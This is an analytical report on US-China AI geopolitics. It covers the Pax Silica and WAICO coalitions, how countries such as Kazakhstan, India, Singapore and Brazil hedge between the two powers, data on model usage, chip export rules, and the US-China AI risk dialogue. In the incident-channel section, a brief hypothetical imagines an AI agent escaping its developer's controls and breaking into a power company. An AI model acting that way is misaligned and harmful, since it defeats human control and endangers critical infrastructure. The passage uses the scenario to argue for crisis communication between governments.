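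Advanced chips are what many governments want most, but Pax Silica does not control them. Helberg works at the State Department, while the Commerce Department issues the chip licences. The November chip rule treats Singapore, which has signed both Pax Silica declarations, the same as Indonesia and Brazil, which are founding members of WAICO, so a country's choice of coalition made no visible difference to its treatment.

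The Commerce Department could fairly reply that it was trying to stop diversion, and that smugglers can operate in a country whatever declarations it has signed. A coalition that wants to protect sensitive technology should perhaps police its own members hardest, particularly a trading centre like Singapore. But a trusted partner can then still be a risky destination, which makes the promise of access to the "full stack" worth much less.

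The United Arab Emirates has better terms under the rule, probably because of bilateral talks. Helberg singled out its AI Acceleration Partnership with Washington at the June summit, according to The National's *At the US Institute of Peace, the US announced new initiatives* (2026). A government that wants chips is therefore likely to gain more from negotiating directly with Washington than from joining a working group.

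Pax Silica also has little power to punish its members. Under the draft letter, its harshest penalty was removal, after which a member would lose its introductions and some standing in Washington. Governments fear licence refusals and the Entity List more, and the United States can use those against anyone, member or not.

WAICO has the opposite weakness, because China has models to share but few chips. In Beijing, Ghaebi asked for affordable access to computing power for all countries, but China has little to give, and a treaty will not change that for some years.

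China's models, however, are available without WAICO. A developer in a country with no ties to the organization can download Alibaba's Qwen models as easily as one in Kazakhstan. Qwen passed three billion downloads in six months, compared with 418 million for Google's Gemma and 227 million for Meta's Llama across 2026, according to figures from the model-sharing site Hugging Face cited by The Next Web. These totals overstate the number of people using each model because automated systems download the same files repeatedly, but the difference is still large.

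WAICO could add training and common standards. Chinese state media say that China will provide 5,000 AI training places for developing countries, though nobody has independently confirmed the figure. The standards could matter more in the long run, because Chinese suppliers would have a lasting advantage in any country that wrote its technical requirements to suit their models and equipment. Lu and Winter-Levy hope that American exports will likewise spread American standards.

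The Business Times warns against dismissing WAICO as theatre, arguing that it does not need authority to shape how the world uses AI. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, argues that in the wider rivalry the side with the most money does not always win, because speed, low cost and soft power also count. Both arguments are about what WAICO might become. At the end of November 2026 it had published no technical standards, so none could yet favour anyone.

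WAICO may prove harder to dismantle than Pax Silica. Members that have ratified a treaty normally have to withdraw formally, and an organisation with a building and permanent staff tends to survive changes of government. A future American president could let Pax Silica lapse by not calling the next meeting. The United States could not easily have made Pax Silica a treaty, because that would have needed the votes of two-thirds of the Senate. The State Department avoided that vote by using a declaration. This also spared its partners from ratification, and most of them would probably not have ratified a treaty against their largest supplier within a year.

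## How countries in between have chosen

Few governments outside the United States and China make a single, permanent choice between the two powers, although the State Department's draft letter treated the choice between Pax Silica and WAICO that way. Most buy chips from one power, telecoms equipment from the other and AI models from both, often deciding each purchase separately. Scholars of international relations call this *hedging*, which means keeping working ties with both powers to avoid depending on either.

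### What a government weighs

Washington has the advantage in chips. In 2025 only the United States could export advanced AI chips in quantity, and according to Lu and Winter-Levy, Amazon, Microsoft and Google control 59% of the world's largest data centres. A government that wants to train large models therefore has no real alternative to US suppliers. It has more choice if it only wants to run models that are already trained, because DeepSeek's models also work on Huawei's weaker chips.

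China competes better on price and loan terms. Chinese cloud companies in Southeast Asia usually charge 20 to 40% less than American ones, and Chinese state banks lend to risky borrowers without demanding economic or political reforms, though they may expect support on foreign policy. Chinese companies also sell data centres, networks and financing as one package. But American companies and private investors bring much larger sums to the places they favour. Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021, according to HeadTopics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*, a machine-compiled digest of press reports.

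Chinese companies also lead in models that a government can run on its own computers, since most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese. Alibaba says its Qwen3 models handle 119 languages and dialects, including Bengali, Burmese and Urdu, while Meta's Llama 4 covers 12. Lu and Winter-Levy doubt that the real gap is that large, but they think the claim shows which company is trying to win these markets. The lead may not last, because Beijing is considering limits on foreign access to some of China's leading models, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post.

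These countries' trade and security ties were mostly in place long before AI mattered. China is the largest trading partner of Brazil, Chile and Indonesia, but Indonesia regards the United States as its preferred security partner, and the Gulf states host American bases. A government that broke completely with either power would suffer in areas unrelated to AI.

Governments also care about what they must promise in return, and about what Washington promises them. Lu and Winter-Levy advised Washington to ask buyers to align their export controls with American ones and remove Chinese networking equipment from sensitive systems. In March 2026 the Indian analyst Konark Bhandari wrote in *India Signs the Pax Silica* that Washington should at least assure its customers that it would not arbitrarily withdraw technology they had adopted. Three months later the Commerce Department's order led Anthropic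 to shut off Fable 5 for everyone.

### Kazakhstan joins both, India joins one

Kazakhstan signed the Pax Silica declaration in June 2026 and the WAICO agreement on 16 July. American officials had welcomed it as the first Central Asian member of Pax Silica and a source of critical minerals. At the Shanghai conference a few weeks after the Pax Silica signing, President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev praised China's leadership and said that WAICO could become a leading international institution for AI, according to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua.

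Pax Silica may bring American investment to Kazakhstan's mines, while joining WAICO pleases China, with which Kazakhstan shares a long border and trades heavily. Kazakhstan has balanced Russia, China and the West since the 1990s under what it calls a "multi-vector" foreign policy, so joining both groups was normal for it. The Kazakh embassy in Washington did not answer a request for comment when Reuters reported the US objection. Saying nothing may be Kazakhstan's best way to keep both memberships while the letter remains unsent.

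India joined only Pax Silica, and it was not at the launch in December 2025. The American ambassador, Sergio Gor, announced in January that India would be invited, and it signed in New Delhi on 20 February 2026, the last day of an AI summit it was hosting. Bloomberg Law's *India Formally Joins US-Led Pact on Supply Chain Security* (2026) presents the signing as part of a reset after a turbulent year. Washington had raised tariffs on many Indian goods to 50% in August 2025, partly because India was buying Russian oil, and the two governments had agreed on an interim trade deal shortly before the signing.

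Bhandari gives access to computing power as another reason. India has built its own models and applications, but they depend on chips from Nvidia and Google. Pax Silica offered access to American technology, which the Diffusion Rule would have limited.

He still expects India to hedge against "any crippling dependence" on the United States. India has kept Huawei out of its mobile networks, and he thinks it might also exclude Chinese companies from its AI supply chain, for its own reasons rather than to please Washington. Indian companies may resist even that because Chinese hardware is cheap. India later signed the San Francisco Declaration in November, according to The Tribune's *India, US, 8 other nations sign pact to safeguard AI supply chains*.

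India is hedging, but it isn't neutral between the US and China. It has fought a border conflict with China and banned hundreds of Chinese apps, and it also wants to be able to leave an American supplier.

### The Emirates' bargain

The United Arab Emirates' bargain to give up Chinese technology for American chips mainly concerned one company, though it is usually cited as an example of a country making that trade.

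G42, based in Abu Dhabi, is the leading AI company in the United Arab Emirates, and its chairman is also the country's national security adviser. In December 2023, soon after Washington began to require licences for advanced chips going to the Gulf, G42's chief executive told the Financial Times that the company was phasing out Chinese hardware for the sake of its American partners. In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42. The New York Times reported that G42 had agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its operations under a security arrangement it had worked out with the US government. The largest reward came in November 2025, when the Commerce Department approved the sale to G42 of chips equivalent to as many as 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell processors.

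The Emirates had earlier refused a similar demand. Washington had pressed them to remove Huawei from their mobile networks as part of a deal for 50 F-35 fighter jets, and in December 2021 they suspended the talks. They also objected to the deal's cost and to restrictions on how they could use the aircraft, among other things. Even so, they seem to have been willing to give up Chinese equipment in one company's data centres but not in the national telecoms system. Replacing a national network costs far more, and by 2023 they badly wanted AI chips.

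The bargain did not end Chinese influence on Emirati AI. In September 2025, G42 and an Abu Dhabi university released K2 Think, a model they had built on Alibaba's Qwen. Bhandari notes American concern that the Emirates increasingly "engage with China in developing their AI capacity". The Emirates nevertheless signed the San Francisco Declaration, according to *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026).

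### Singapore and its neighbours

Singapore signed the same declaration on 15 November 2026 and learned the next day that importers there would need licences for advanced chips. It did not retaliate or threaten to leave Pax Silica. Its ministries said they were exploring how to arrange "trusted access for Singapore companies" with American officials, according to The Business Times' *Singapore to ‘carefully’ study new US advanced semiconductor export controls*.

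Prime Minister Lawrence Wong argued that the figures behind the suspicion were misleading. Nvidia attributed 22% of its global revenue to sales in Singapore, but only 1% of its chips were in use there, according to 2025 statistics that HeadTopics cites. Most of the rest never entered the country, because buyers book the sale in Singapore and have the chips delivered elsewhere. Wong expected the rule to reduce that trade somewhat and called the effect manageable. He was more worried about chips for Singapore's own data centres and offered to help American officials inspect them.

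Wong limited his offer by saying that Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls, although it acts against companies that use Singapore to get around them. This lets him cooperate with Washington without conceding that American law applies in Singapore. The distinction also matters for relations with Beijing, which objects to American rules that apply in third countries.

Singapore is less closely aligned with Washington in its choice of AI models. In late 2025 AI Singapore, a government-funded programme, released a Qwen-based version of its language model for Southeast Asia. Maria Monica Wihardja of the ISEAS-Yusof Ishak Institute told CNA that Southeast Asian governments have tried to stay "neutral" and to welcome data-centre investment from both powers. She thinks this "dual-stack" approach makes them look like friends of their friends' enemies. The openness that attracted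 investors therefore also contributed to the controls.

The other Southeast Asian governments under the new rule mostly promised to cooperate:

- Thailand's vice-minister for commerce, Kirida Bhaopichitr, said her country did not want to be a hub for shipping American goods on to China and would examine data centres more closely (Ang (2026), in *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*).
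- Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said that data-centre operators should comply and that his ministry would pass the requirements on to all 117 approved projects. He also said that Malaysia had yet to receive evidence that tenants had re-exported chips, and that "We cannot simply accuse".
- Indonesia said it was reviewing the rule and asking companies how it would affect them.

Indonesia is a founding member of WAICO and relies on Huawei for parts of its telecoms networks and undersea cables, but it has also helped American investigators. Earlier in 2026 its officials raided the local office of Megaspeed, the Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips, as part of an inquiry the FBI had requested. They found server racks with no processors in them.

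Alignment can also provoke opposition at home. Tens of thousands of Filipinos have protested against a proposed Pax Silica technology hub about the size of 3,000 football fields (Maxwell (2026), in *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF*). A government can't easily build a data-centre complex without the consent of local residents, even if it can sign a declaration quickly.

### Latin America's split

In June 2026 Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador and Panama joined Pax Silica. In July Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua and Venezuela signed the WAICO agreement. Mexico and Colombia are on neither list.

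An article in E-International Relations, an academic website, attributes the split to two old traditions in the region's foreign policy. "Americanist" governments expect loyalty to Washington to earn them favours, while "autonomist" governments try to reduce their dependence on Washington by working with other powers, of which China is now the most important. On this account, AI gave governments a new occasion to act on an existing division. This fits the fact that Argentina's Javier Milei and El Salvador's Nayib Bukele had courted President Trump well before Pax Silica existed.

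The members of Pax Silica also have something specific to offer. Argentina and Chile have lithium. Jacob Helberg, who runs the coalition, pointed to Costa Rica and El Salvador as nearby places for American companies to locate production. Panama has the canal, and it has gone furthest in distancing itself from China. President Trump vowed in 2025 to retake control of the canal. Panama left China's Belt and Road infrastructure programme that February, and in January 2026 its Supreme Court annulled the legal basis for a Hong Kong company's concessions at two canal ports.

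Panama then became the site of one of Pax Silica's few concrete projects. Panama's ports and customs authorities are to test an AI system that checks cargo records and gives trusted shipments of chips and minerals a "Fast Lane". The State Department wants to commit up to $50 million, which is small compared with the cost of a large data centre but more than most members are publicly known to have received.

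Brazil wants more say over AI. Celso Amorim, a veteran Brazilian diplomat, said that neither Latin America nor Europe leads in AI and that there are only "two poles, the United States and China". WAICO offered Brazil a place as a founding member and easier access to open models. Brazil has not turned away from American companies, which already have a foothold in its cloud market. Chile has hedged in the opposite direction. It signed Pax Silica, even though Chinese companies such as Huawei have invested in networks and data centres in Chile, Brazil and Colombia.

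Cuba had little to decide. It is under an American arms embargo, so Washington would refuse it advanced chips by default, and Pax Silica's promise of access had no value to it.

### The choices side by side

The licensing column below applies to ordinary local buyers. American-owned companies face lighter rules in some of these countries, and Chinese-owned ones need a licence everywhere.

| Country | Pax Silica | WAICO | US licence for advanced chips, November 2026 | Main AI suppliers |
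|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kazakhstan | Yes | Yes | Needed | American chips; models from both powers |
| India | Yes | No | Not needed | Nvidia and Google chips; domestic and foreign models |
| Singapore | Yes | No | Needed since November 2026 | Nvidia chips; American clouds; Qwen in a national model |
| United Arab Emirates | Yes | No | Needed, with an exception for approved entities | Nvidia and Microsoft; domestic models, one built on Qwen |
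| Chile | Yes | No | Not needed | American chatbots; some Chinese networks and data centres |
| Argentina, Costa Rica, El Salvador, Panama | Yes | No | Not needed | Mostly American chatbots |
| Indonesia | No | Yes | Needed since November 2026 | American and Chinese clouds; Huawei networks |
| Brazil | No | Yes | Needed since November 2026 | American clouds; some Chinese networks and data centres |
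| Cuba | No | Yes | Refused by default | DeepSeek has about half the chatbot market |

Six of the Pax Silica members in the table need no licence, but membership probably doesn't explain all six cases. Costa Rica and El Salvador import few AI chips and are not known to be involved in smuggling them, so they would probably need no licence even if they had not joined.

### Which models people use

Governments sign declarations, but companies and individuals choose most of the AI models. Three kinds of data track those choices, and their results differ widely.

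About 93% of visits to American and Chinese AI services' websites in August 2025 went to the American ones, according to *U.S.-China Competition for Artificial Intelligence Markets* (Wang and Siler-Evans, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND. The study used estimates from the analytics company Similarweb of visits from 135 countries to 7 American and 13 Chinese services. The Chinese share jumped from 3% to 13% in the two months after DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, but fell back to about 6% by August as American traffic kept growing.

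The Chinese share varied widely by region. From January to August 2025 it exceeded 10% in 30 countries and 20% in 11. The largest gains were in Russia, the Middle East, Africa and South America, and the smallest were in Europe, Australia, East Asia and South Asia. In Yemen the share rose from about 5% to 35%.

Wang and Siler-Evans found that poorer countries used Chinese models more, with a correlation of −0.25 between the Chinese share and income per person. The link is statistically significant and holds after controlling for political freedom, but it is weak, accounting for only about 6% of the variation between countries. They also doubt that price is the direct cause. Chinese models cost paying developers a quarter to a sixth as much as American ones, but about 98% of ChatGPT's users pay nothing. Language coverage and diplomatic activity also explained little, so there is reason to doubt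 that WAICO will change which chatbot people use.

The study excludes phone apps, direct connections between software and models, and models that people run on their own machines. Leaving out that last group in particular understates the use of Chinese models, since most leading American models cannot be downloaded.

Microsoft's estimates cover a different part of AI use and are based on anonymised data from its own products, adjusted for each country's devices, internet access and population. Its *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) estimates DeepSeek's market share at 89% in China, 56% in Belarus, 49% in Cuba and 43% in Russia. It puts use of DeepSeek in Africa at two to four times the level in other regions, and attributes this to free access and promotion through partners such as Huawei. People in Israel and South Korea, who already had alternatives that suited them, hardly use it. Microsoft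 sells competing AI products and has reason to draw attention to a Chinese rival, but the regional pattern broadly matches RAND's.

American AI companies don't officially serve Belarus, Cuba or Russia, all of which are friendly with China. Some people there use ChatGPT through connections that hide their location, so the figures may overstate DeepSeek's share. Still, these countries are the clearest cases in which exclusion from American technology has coincided with heavy use of Chinese technology.

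Developers' choices look much better for China. OpenRouter lets programmers send requests to many companies' models through one account, and counts the tokens, or fragments of text, that each model processes. Chinese models handled about 16% of its traffic in August 2025. By December, Chinese open-source models had reached nearly 30%, according to a report by OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz described in *Chinese open-source AI models capture nearly 30% of global usage* (Shah, 2025). *LLM Market Share*, a commercial analysis by Ermut, puts all Chinese models at 51% of developer use in November 2025 but only about 7% of web visits. The 30% and 51% figures probably differ because they cover different periods and sets of models.

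In February 2026 the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026) reported that Chinese models had processed about 5.16 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, against 2.7 trillion for American ones. At the price ratios in the RAND study, however, developers would have spent only a third to a half as much on the Chinese models as on the American ones. OpenRouter also attracts programmers who shop around, and its counts exclude the many large companies that buy directly from OpenAI, Anthropic or a cloud provider. The totals also don't show which countries the developers live in.

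RAND's data end in August 2025 and Microsoft's at the end of that year, so neither can show what Pax Silica or WAICO changed. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) has later figures, but they cover AI use in general. The Emirates rank first, with 70.1% of people aged 15 to 64 using AI, and Singapore second, with 63.4%. Interrupted access to American technology would therefore hurt these two Pax Silica members more than almost any other country.

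### Whether pressure wins alignment or produces hedging

Defenders of a hard line say that governments side with Washington when it makes them choose. Critics say that the pressure leads them to keep a Chinese alternative. The national cases give some support to each side, but for different kinds of decisions.

The Emirates and Panama are the best evidence that pressure works. In both, a Chinese company lost business after an American demand. But the Emirates also received something valuable in return, and the demand applied to one company, which could comply without the state changing its foreign policy. Panama faced a threat over its territory, which Washington could hardly repeat in every country where it wants to sell AI. A court annulled the port concessions, and it may have done so on legal grounds.

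Southeast Asia's response to the November 2026 rule is further evidence of compliance, though only of a narrow kind. No government there told its companies to ignore the licences, and several promised more inspections. The consequences of refusing were easy to see, since Washington had put Megaspeed and its Thai and Malaysian subsidiaries on its trade blacklist the week after the rule came out, according to HeadTopics' *US Adds AI Chip License Rules for Five Nations*. But governments can police chips without choosing a side. Indonesia can do so while remaining in WAICO, just as Malaysia could step back from Huawei's Ascend chips in 2025 without joining an American coalition.

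Brazil supports the critics' case better. In July 2025 President Trump announced a 50% tariff on Brazilian goods, partly because Brazil was prosecuting its former president Jair Bolsonaro, and a year later Brazil helped to found WAICO. It is uncertain whether the tariff influenced that decision. Brazil had been deepening its technological ties with China for years, and Lu and Winter-Levy described it as a country inclined to hedge before the tariff took effect. India faced a tariff of the same size and still joined the American coalition, though relations were improving by then.

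US pressure can't have been the original cause of hedging by Kazakhstan, Indonesia and Brazil, because all three were hedging before Washington objected. Pressure may still make them hedge more, but showing this would require evidence that their behaviour changed after a particular threat.

WAICO's growth in the summer of 2026 is weak evidence of such a change, because most of the new members signed before Reuters reported the draft letter in August. Membership rose from 29 to 38, and according to Fudan University, five of the nine new countries signed on 31 July. At most four could have signed in response to the report, and they may have planned to do so anyway. The total was still 38 in November, according to the Russian business site Клерк.ру, so the report did not set off a rush to join.

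Some of the new members also had other motives. Iran and Sudan had no prospect of joining an American technology coalition. The Tehran Times reports that Iran's delegate complained of "unilateral coercive measures" at WAICO's first meeting, presumably meaning American sanctions, which are much older than the letter.

The letter did not clearly deter anyone either. Kazakhstan has not publicly left either group. Zerkalo.az's *Китай предложил ЕС присоединиться к альянсу в сфере ИИ*, citing the Brussels outlet Rapporteur, reports that China invited the European Commission to join WAICO in October 2026, although the Commission had already signed Pax Silica on behalf of the whole EU. If the Commission declines, the American warning may not be the reason, since no EU country had joined WAICO before the letter leaked.

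In July 2025, before Pax Silica or WAICO existed, Lu and Winter-Levy wrote that if Washington refused to tolerate any Chinese presence, it might have to limit itself to small partners such as Costa Rica or Uruguay and give up larger ones such as Indonesia or Nigeria. Costa Rica has since joined Pax Silica, and Indonesia has joined WAICO. Washington did attract India, a very large country, but on terms that left India free to hedge.

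## Talks between Washington and Beijing on AI risk

In the summer of 2026, while the State Department was drafting its letter telling other governments to stay out of Chinese AI initiatives, the Treasury was preparing for talks with Beijing on AI. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI at each of their three meetings between May and November. They agreed on a regular dialogue and an emergency channel, but neither government has published any limit on the AI it may build or use.

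### Geneva and the nuclear understanding

President Biden and Xi agreed to start government talks on AI when they met near San Francisco in November 2023. Officials held the first round in Geneva on 14 May 2024, and both sides called it "constructive", according to *Talks open window for cooperation* (Xu and Yang, 2024) in the state newspaper China Daily. In separate accounts, the White House said it had raised concerns about misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese foreign ministry said it had objected to American restrictions on China's AI industry. Geopolitechs' newsletter post *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* notes that the meeting produced no joint statement, project or rules.

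The two governments held no second round of talks under Biden. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in the Brookings Institution commentary *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, attribute the stall partly to who attended. They want each side to send senior officials together with people who understand the technology.

The two presidents made more progress in Lima on 16 November 2024, when they affirmed that humans should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their written accounts of the meeting. *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Camp and Bachman, 2025), a paper from Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, calls it the most significant result of talks that had otherwise achieved little.

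The promise probably required little of either country, since neither was known to want a machine that could launch missiles by itself. It also covers only the final decision. If software that scans satellite data wrongly reported a missile attack and a president with ten minutes to respond ordered a strike, neither government would have broken the promise, because a human would have made the decision. Analysts at Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, consider a complete ban on AI in nuclear command and communications unrealistic and would rather have the two countries identify specific red lines, though the analysts have not published any.

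### Three summits in 2026

The second Trump administration let the dialogue lapse for more than a year. At Davos in January 2026, Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences called on the two governments to revive it, according to the newsletter aisafetychina.

By the time Trump visited Beijing in May, new American models had made AI risk a more urgent subject. The Carnegie Endowment pointed out before the visit that Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 had found security flaws that experts had missed for decades. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had warned that criminals or hostile states could use AI to attack American banks on a large scale. After the summit he told CNBC that the talks would look for ways to "make sure nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models", according to Semafor. On 19 May the Chinese foreign ministry said the presidents had agreed to a dialogue on AI between the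 two governments (Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026)).

The first round took place in September, days before Xi's state visit to Washington. Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led it, according to the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026). China's Commerce Ministry said it was part of the two countries' regular trade consultations (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)). Diplomats and national security officials had held the talks in Geneva, but now the officials who negotiate tariffs and rare earths were also responsible for AI risk.

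At the end of Xi's visit, the White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, along with a channel for reporting incidents. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) quotes the announcement, which also said that both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". China published a very similar list of results, but it called the talks the "China-U.S. AI dialogue" and used "artificial intelligence" throughout (Xinhua, *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit*, 2026). The choice of word hardly matters in itself, but the discrepancy suggests caution about anything that only one government says the other has accepted.

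Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote after the summit that the dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Trump was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times.

The third meeting was in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. It came three days after the Commerce Department released its rule on remote access to chips. Earlier on the day of the meeting, Trump had told the APEC leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI". He called the technology "almost completely good", but said it had "some bad elements" that needed careful management (Anews' *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’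 of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026)).

Trump's rejection of global rules can be reconciled with his talks with Xi. A majority in the UN General Assembly can adopt a text over American objections, while talks with Beijing produce nothing unless Washington agrees. Both leaders also avoid answering to the other 191 UN members, many of which would be harmed by an AI accident in either country. But Trump seems to have kept his objection to detailed rules even in private. Realitatea's *Trump a dezvăluit ce a discutat cu Xi Jinping între patru ochi*, a Romanian account of a Reuters story, reports that he told NBC he and Xi both thought at least minimal safeguards would be a good thing. Asked what these would be, he said they had not gone into definitions.

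### Two accounts of what they agreed

China published its account of the Shenzhen meeting the same day. In it, Xi says the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control" (Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026)). This was Xi's proposal, and the Chinese account does not list it among the points the two sides agreed on. The White House had not published its own account by the following day, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, so the American version comes mainly from interviews with Trump and Bessent.

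| Subject | American account | Chinese account | What neither has published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange by November | "AI dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next round in November | An agenda or results |
| Incident channel | Agreed in September | Agreed in September | What counts as an incident, and what each side must report |
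| Tests before release | Bessent expects the two sides to exchange best practices | Not in the September list or the Shenzhen account | Which tests and which models |
| Military decisions | Bessent says that humans must always be involved | Xi says AI must stay under human control, without referring to the military | A definition of a major military action, or any means of checking |
| Nuclear weapons (2024) | Humans control the decision to use them | The same | Rules for AI in warning systems |

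The dialogue and the channel are the firmest results because both governments announced them in writing within a day of each other. The governments also kept to a schedule at first, and United Daily News reported that both had confirmed 27 November for the second round.

The incident channel was still not working in mid-November. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what the two sides would have to tell each other. If an AI agent that a Chinese company was testing escaped its controls and broke into an American power company, Washington would want to know quickly whether the Chinese government had ordered the attack. Beijing might not know about the agent yet, or might not want to admit that a Chinese company had lost control of it. For the channel to help,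 the two governments would have to agree in advance on who makes the call, how soon, whether the other side has to answer, and whether a call counts as an admission of fault.

Some commentators compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone", which was actually a teleprinter line. The 1963 agreement that set up that line specified its equipment, cable route and radio backup. Having a line does not guarantee that both sides will use it, and in February 2023 China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

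The two militaries also promised in September to sign a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. An AI-driven cyberattack on a military network could fall under either arrangement, so officials would need to know which one to use.

The exchange of testing practices is less firmly established. Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that he expected the two sides to share how they evaluate advanced models before release. This would not give either country access to the other's models. Chinese and American testers would probably have to share their code and the models' full answers, as well as descriptions of their methods, before either could rely on the other's results. The American and Singaporean institutes shared both code and full answers.

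### An unwritten promise about military AI

Bessent presented the understanding on military decisions as one of the main achievements of the trip. He told CNBC on 20 November that the presidents had agreed humans should always be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes". He added that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions" (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)).

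Bessent's two versions set different limits. The first would cover every military decision in which AI plays a part, which would change a great deal for the American armed forces. It would probably rule out the automatic mode of ship-defence guns such as the American Phalanx, which can fire at incoming missiles without a person approving each shot. The second would allow that and much else, because a single shot at a missile is hardly a major military action. American policy already requires commanders to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, which does not ban autonomous weapons, so the second version would probably change little.

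VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement after the talks included the agreement. Trump, Xi and Russia's President Vladimir Putin adopted a joint declaration in Shenzhen, but Realitatea says its four points dealt with strategic stability, international security, oil supplies and reform of the UN. China's silence on Bessent's claim may mean that Xi agreed in general terms and his officials saw no reason to write it down, or that Bessent presented Xi's remark about human control as a stronger commitment than it was. The Lima understanding of 2024 has a much firmer basis because the two governments published matching wording.

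Even a written promise would be hard to check, because satellites can be used to count missile silos but not to tell whether an officer considered a target or just approved a computer's recommendation. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that the Chinese military wants AI to help it make decisions faster than its opponents. He thinks that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations. He also said that researchers still lack concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or escalate a war, which governments would need to write sensible limits.

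The two countries have no obvious forum for that work. Both declined to endorse the declaration on military AI at the A Coruña summit in February, and a dialogue led by finance and trade officials is an odd place to discuss weapons. Camp and Bachman recommended a separate official dialogue on military AI in 2025.

### Risks that need China in the room

The United States can address many AI risks without Chinese cooperation. It can protect children from harmful chatbots, for example, or stop its own agencies from using unreliable software. It has less control over a danger that can begin in either country and do damage anywhere. The Carnegie Endowment makes this argument about powerful models, which it expects China to develop soon. If a Chinese company releases a model that helps criminals break into banks, safeguards on American models will not stop them. By the British estimate, Chinese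 models trail American ones by only months on cybersecurity tasks, so any protection that depends on the American lead may be brief.

This is especially true of open-weight models, because only Beijing can order a Chinese developer not to publish one. Both governments say they want to prevent misuse. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said after the September summit that the two presidents had agreed to work together against the "misuse and abuse of AI" (The New Indian Express' *Xi-Trump summit advances strategic stability in China-US ties* (2026)).

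A second reason for talking is that each side might misread the other. A paper from Tsinghua CISS warns that either government could mistake a cyberattack carried out with AI for deliberate escalation. It also argues that small groups could use AI to make biological weapons, which would benefit neither China nor the United States. An incident channel addresses the risk of misreading fairly directly, but it does much less about biological weapons, because the useful time to act is before a model is released.

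Nuclear arms control is a useful comparison only up to a point. In *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, Asialink, a centre at the University of Melbourne, notes that arms control mostly concerned threats between states, whereas AI also creates risks from private groups and from systems that do not behave as their makers intended. Competing private companies develop American AI, so Washington cannot simply promise how they will behave, and its arrangements with them before a model's release are largely voluntary.

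Both governments also need experts who can define a dangerous capability, test for it, and speak with some authority. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes the lack of matching institutions as a serious obstacle. It estimates that the two sides will need at least one to two years to build technical channels, political oversight and narrow confidence-building measures, starting with cybersecurity and biological misuse. Because the network of AI safety institutes excludes China, the bilateral dialogue is now the main official way that American and Chinese testers could compare methods.

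### Whether chip controls break the talks

China has two reasons to link safety talks to export controls. It believes the controls are meant to hold back its AI industry, and it could see the talks as a further attempt to do so. Paul Triolo, a partner at the consultancy DGA Group, argues that a strategy that attributes Chinese progress to loopholes and theft will make technical safety talks harder. He was responding to a policy memo in which Anthropic favoured both tighter controls and deeper engagement on safety (Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue*).

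So far, the talks have continued alongside US technology restrictions. The Geneva meeting took place seven months after Washington tightened its chip controls in October 2023, and the Shenzhen meeting went ahead three days after the rule on remote access. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected to the rule. Xi then met Trump at the airport, which he had not done for any other foreign leader since taking power in 2012 (Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

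Beijing's reasons for continuing to talk seem to have had little to do with AI safety. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, told Bloomberg that Chinese officials blamed the new curbs on divisions inside the administration and saw Trump as their best chance of stopping more. If that is right, the chip controls helped keep China in the talks, at least for a while, but Beijing could lose much of its interest if Trump became unwilling or unable to restrain his officials.

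Including the AI dialogue in the trade consultations makes it easier to continue when relations are poor, because Bessent and He Lifeng have to meet regularly anyway. But if the trade truce collapses, the AI talks may end too. China has suspended security talks over unrelated disputes before. In July 2024, two months after the Geneva talks, it halted consultations on arms control and nuclear proliferation because of American arms sales to Taiwan. In Shenzhen, Xi again told Trump to avoid major disruptions over Taiwan, so the next interruption may come from a dispute over Taiwan rather than chips.

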